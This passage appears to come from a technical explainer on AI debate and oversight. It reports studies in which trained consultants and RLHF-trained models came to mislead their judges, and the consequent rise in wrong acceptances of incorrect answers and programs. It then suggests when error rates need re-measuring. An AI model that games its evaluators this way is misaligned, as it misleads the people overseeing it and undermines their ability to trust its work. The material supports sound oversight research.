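Choosing the best of several drafts is only a stand-in for training. Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater, based on Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories. Its reward was the confidence of a judge, a GPT-4-Turbo model they had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. The training used no answer key. Afterwards the debater beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time, and on 433 test questions the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than before.

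They trained a consultant in a similar way. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at first and 50% after training, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly change. Accuracy averaged 68% over training, and the consultant defended each answer half the time. If accuracy was 68% both before and after training, these figures imply the following split.

| | Before training | After training |
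|---|---|---|
| Judge believes a consultant who is right | 54% | 68% |
| Judge believes a consultant who is wrong | 18% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 68% | 68% |

The wrong-acceptance rate would have nearly doubled while accuracy stayed constant. The judge had at first doubted consultants too much, so training made its two error rates equal while J stayed at 0.36. Someone still using the original error rates would have concluded from the extra acceptances that the consultant was now right more often.

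By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant seemed to quote less and repeated itself more. The debater's gains carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o, but the consultant's carried over much less well, so some of its new tricks probably worked only on the judge it had trained against. Rebuttal contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after one round, before the debaters could answer each other, as after two. The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen with a dishonest debater whose claims only a good rebuttal could expose.

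### More human errors after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with RLHF changes the errors people make when judging its work. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for answers that people, or a model imitating them, approve of. The researchers trained one model to answer and argue about QuALITY questions, using two different reward models. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it when its programs passed the two easiest tests. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

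| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. Wen and colleagues calculated the wrong-acceptance rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges tried at least as hard as before, spending slightly longer on these programs and writing slightly more tests.

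The cause of the increase is less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories were cut so short during training that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models never saw the stories, so training could only teach the model to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model that could read them, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it did not fall as the reward rose, though it had when they reproduced the original training.

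The study was not repeated with human judges, so nobody knows whether the better-trained model's remaining mistakes were also more convincing. The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. But it shows that a human judge's wrong-acceptance rate can rise by 18 to 24 points in a single training run, even when the model does not improve. A rate measured before training would have been much too low by the end.

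### When to measure again

Different changes call for different measurements. The thresholds below are suggestions based on the worked example.

| What has changed | What to measure again | When to be concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger or further-trained debater, consultant or prover | Both error rates, on its own new arguments, starting with wrong acceptances; for debaters, also the advantage of arguing for the truth | Wrong acceptances rise by 10 points, or the advantage shrinks |
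| A new judge, or new instructions for the judge | Both error rates on the stored labelled set; swap consistency and calibration | Either error rate changes by 10 points |
| Harder questions or a new subject | Both error rates for each subject, starting with wrong rejections | J is close to zero in any subject |
| A new format, such as fewer rounds or no verified quotations | Both error rates, on new transcripts | Either error rate changes by 10 points |
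| Only the share of correct solutions | The corrected share and the reliability of acceptances | The acceptance rate is outside the possible range |

The list includes format because Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when debaters and consultants could not quote the story. Without quotes, the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. A new judge is the easiest change to test, because it can read the old transcripts and no one has to label anything new.

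A 10-point change in an error rate matters because it changes the corrected figure. If the example verifier's wrong-acceptance rate rose from 38% to 48%, the estimated share of correct solutions would fall from 59% to 50%. If instead its wrong-rejection rate rose from 8% to 18%, the estimate would rise to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in wrong acceptances, experimenters would need about 380 incorrect solutions in each of the old and new samples. With about 95 in each, they could reliably detect only a change of 20 points or more.

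If J is near zero on a subject, whatever its earlier value, developers should stop using the judge's verdicts there to reward a model until they have a better judge. Rad and colleagues showed that a model learns nothing from training on such verdicts.

During training, signals that need no answer key can show when a new test is due. For debaters, developers could test again whenever the current version wins 64% of debates against the last version tested (a 100-point rating lead). For a single adviser, the signal is a rise in the approval rate, and the threshold has to be low. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a 10-point threshold would have missed both question-answering runs, where approval rose by only 6.0 and 9.4 points while wrong acceptances rose by about 24. A 5-point threshold would have caught all three runs. Neither signal is enough alone, because approval can stay level if a model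 solves fewer problems but defends its mistakes better. Developers should therefore also run a labelled test at the end of every training run.
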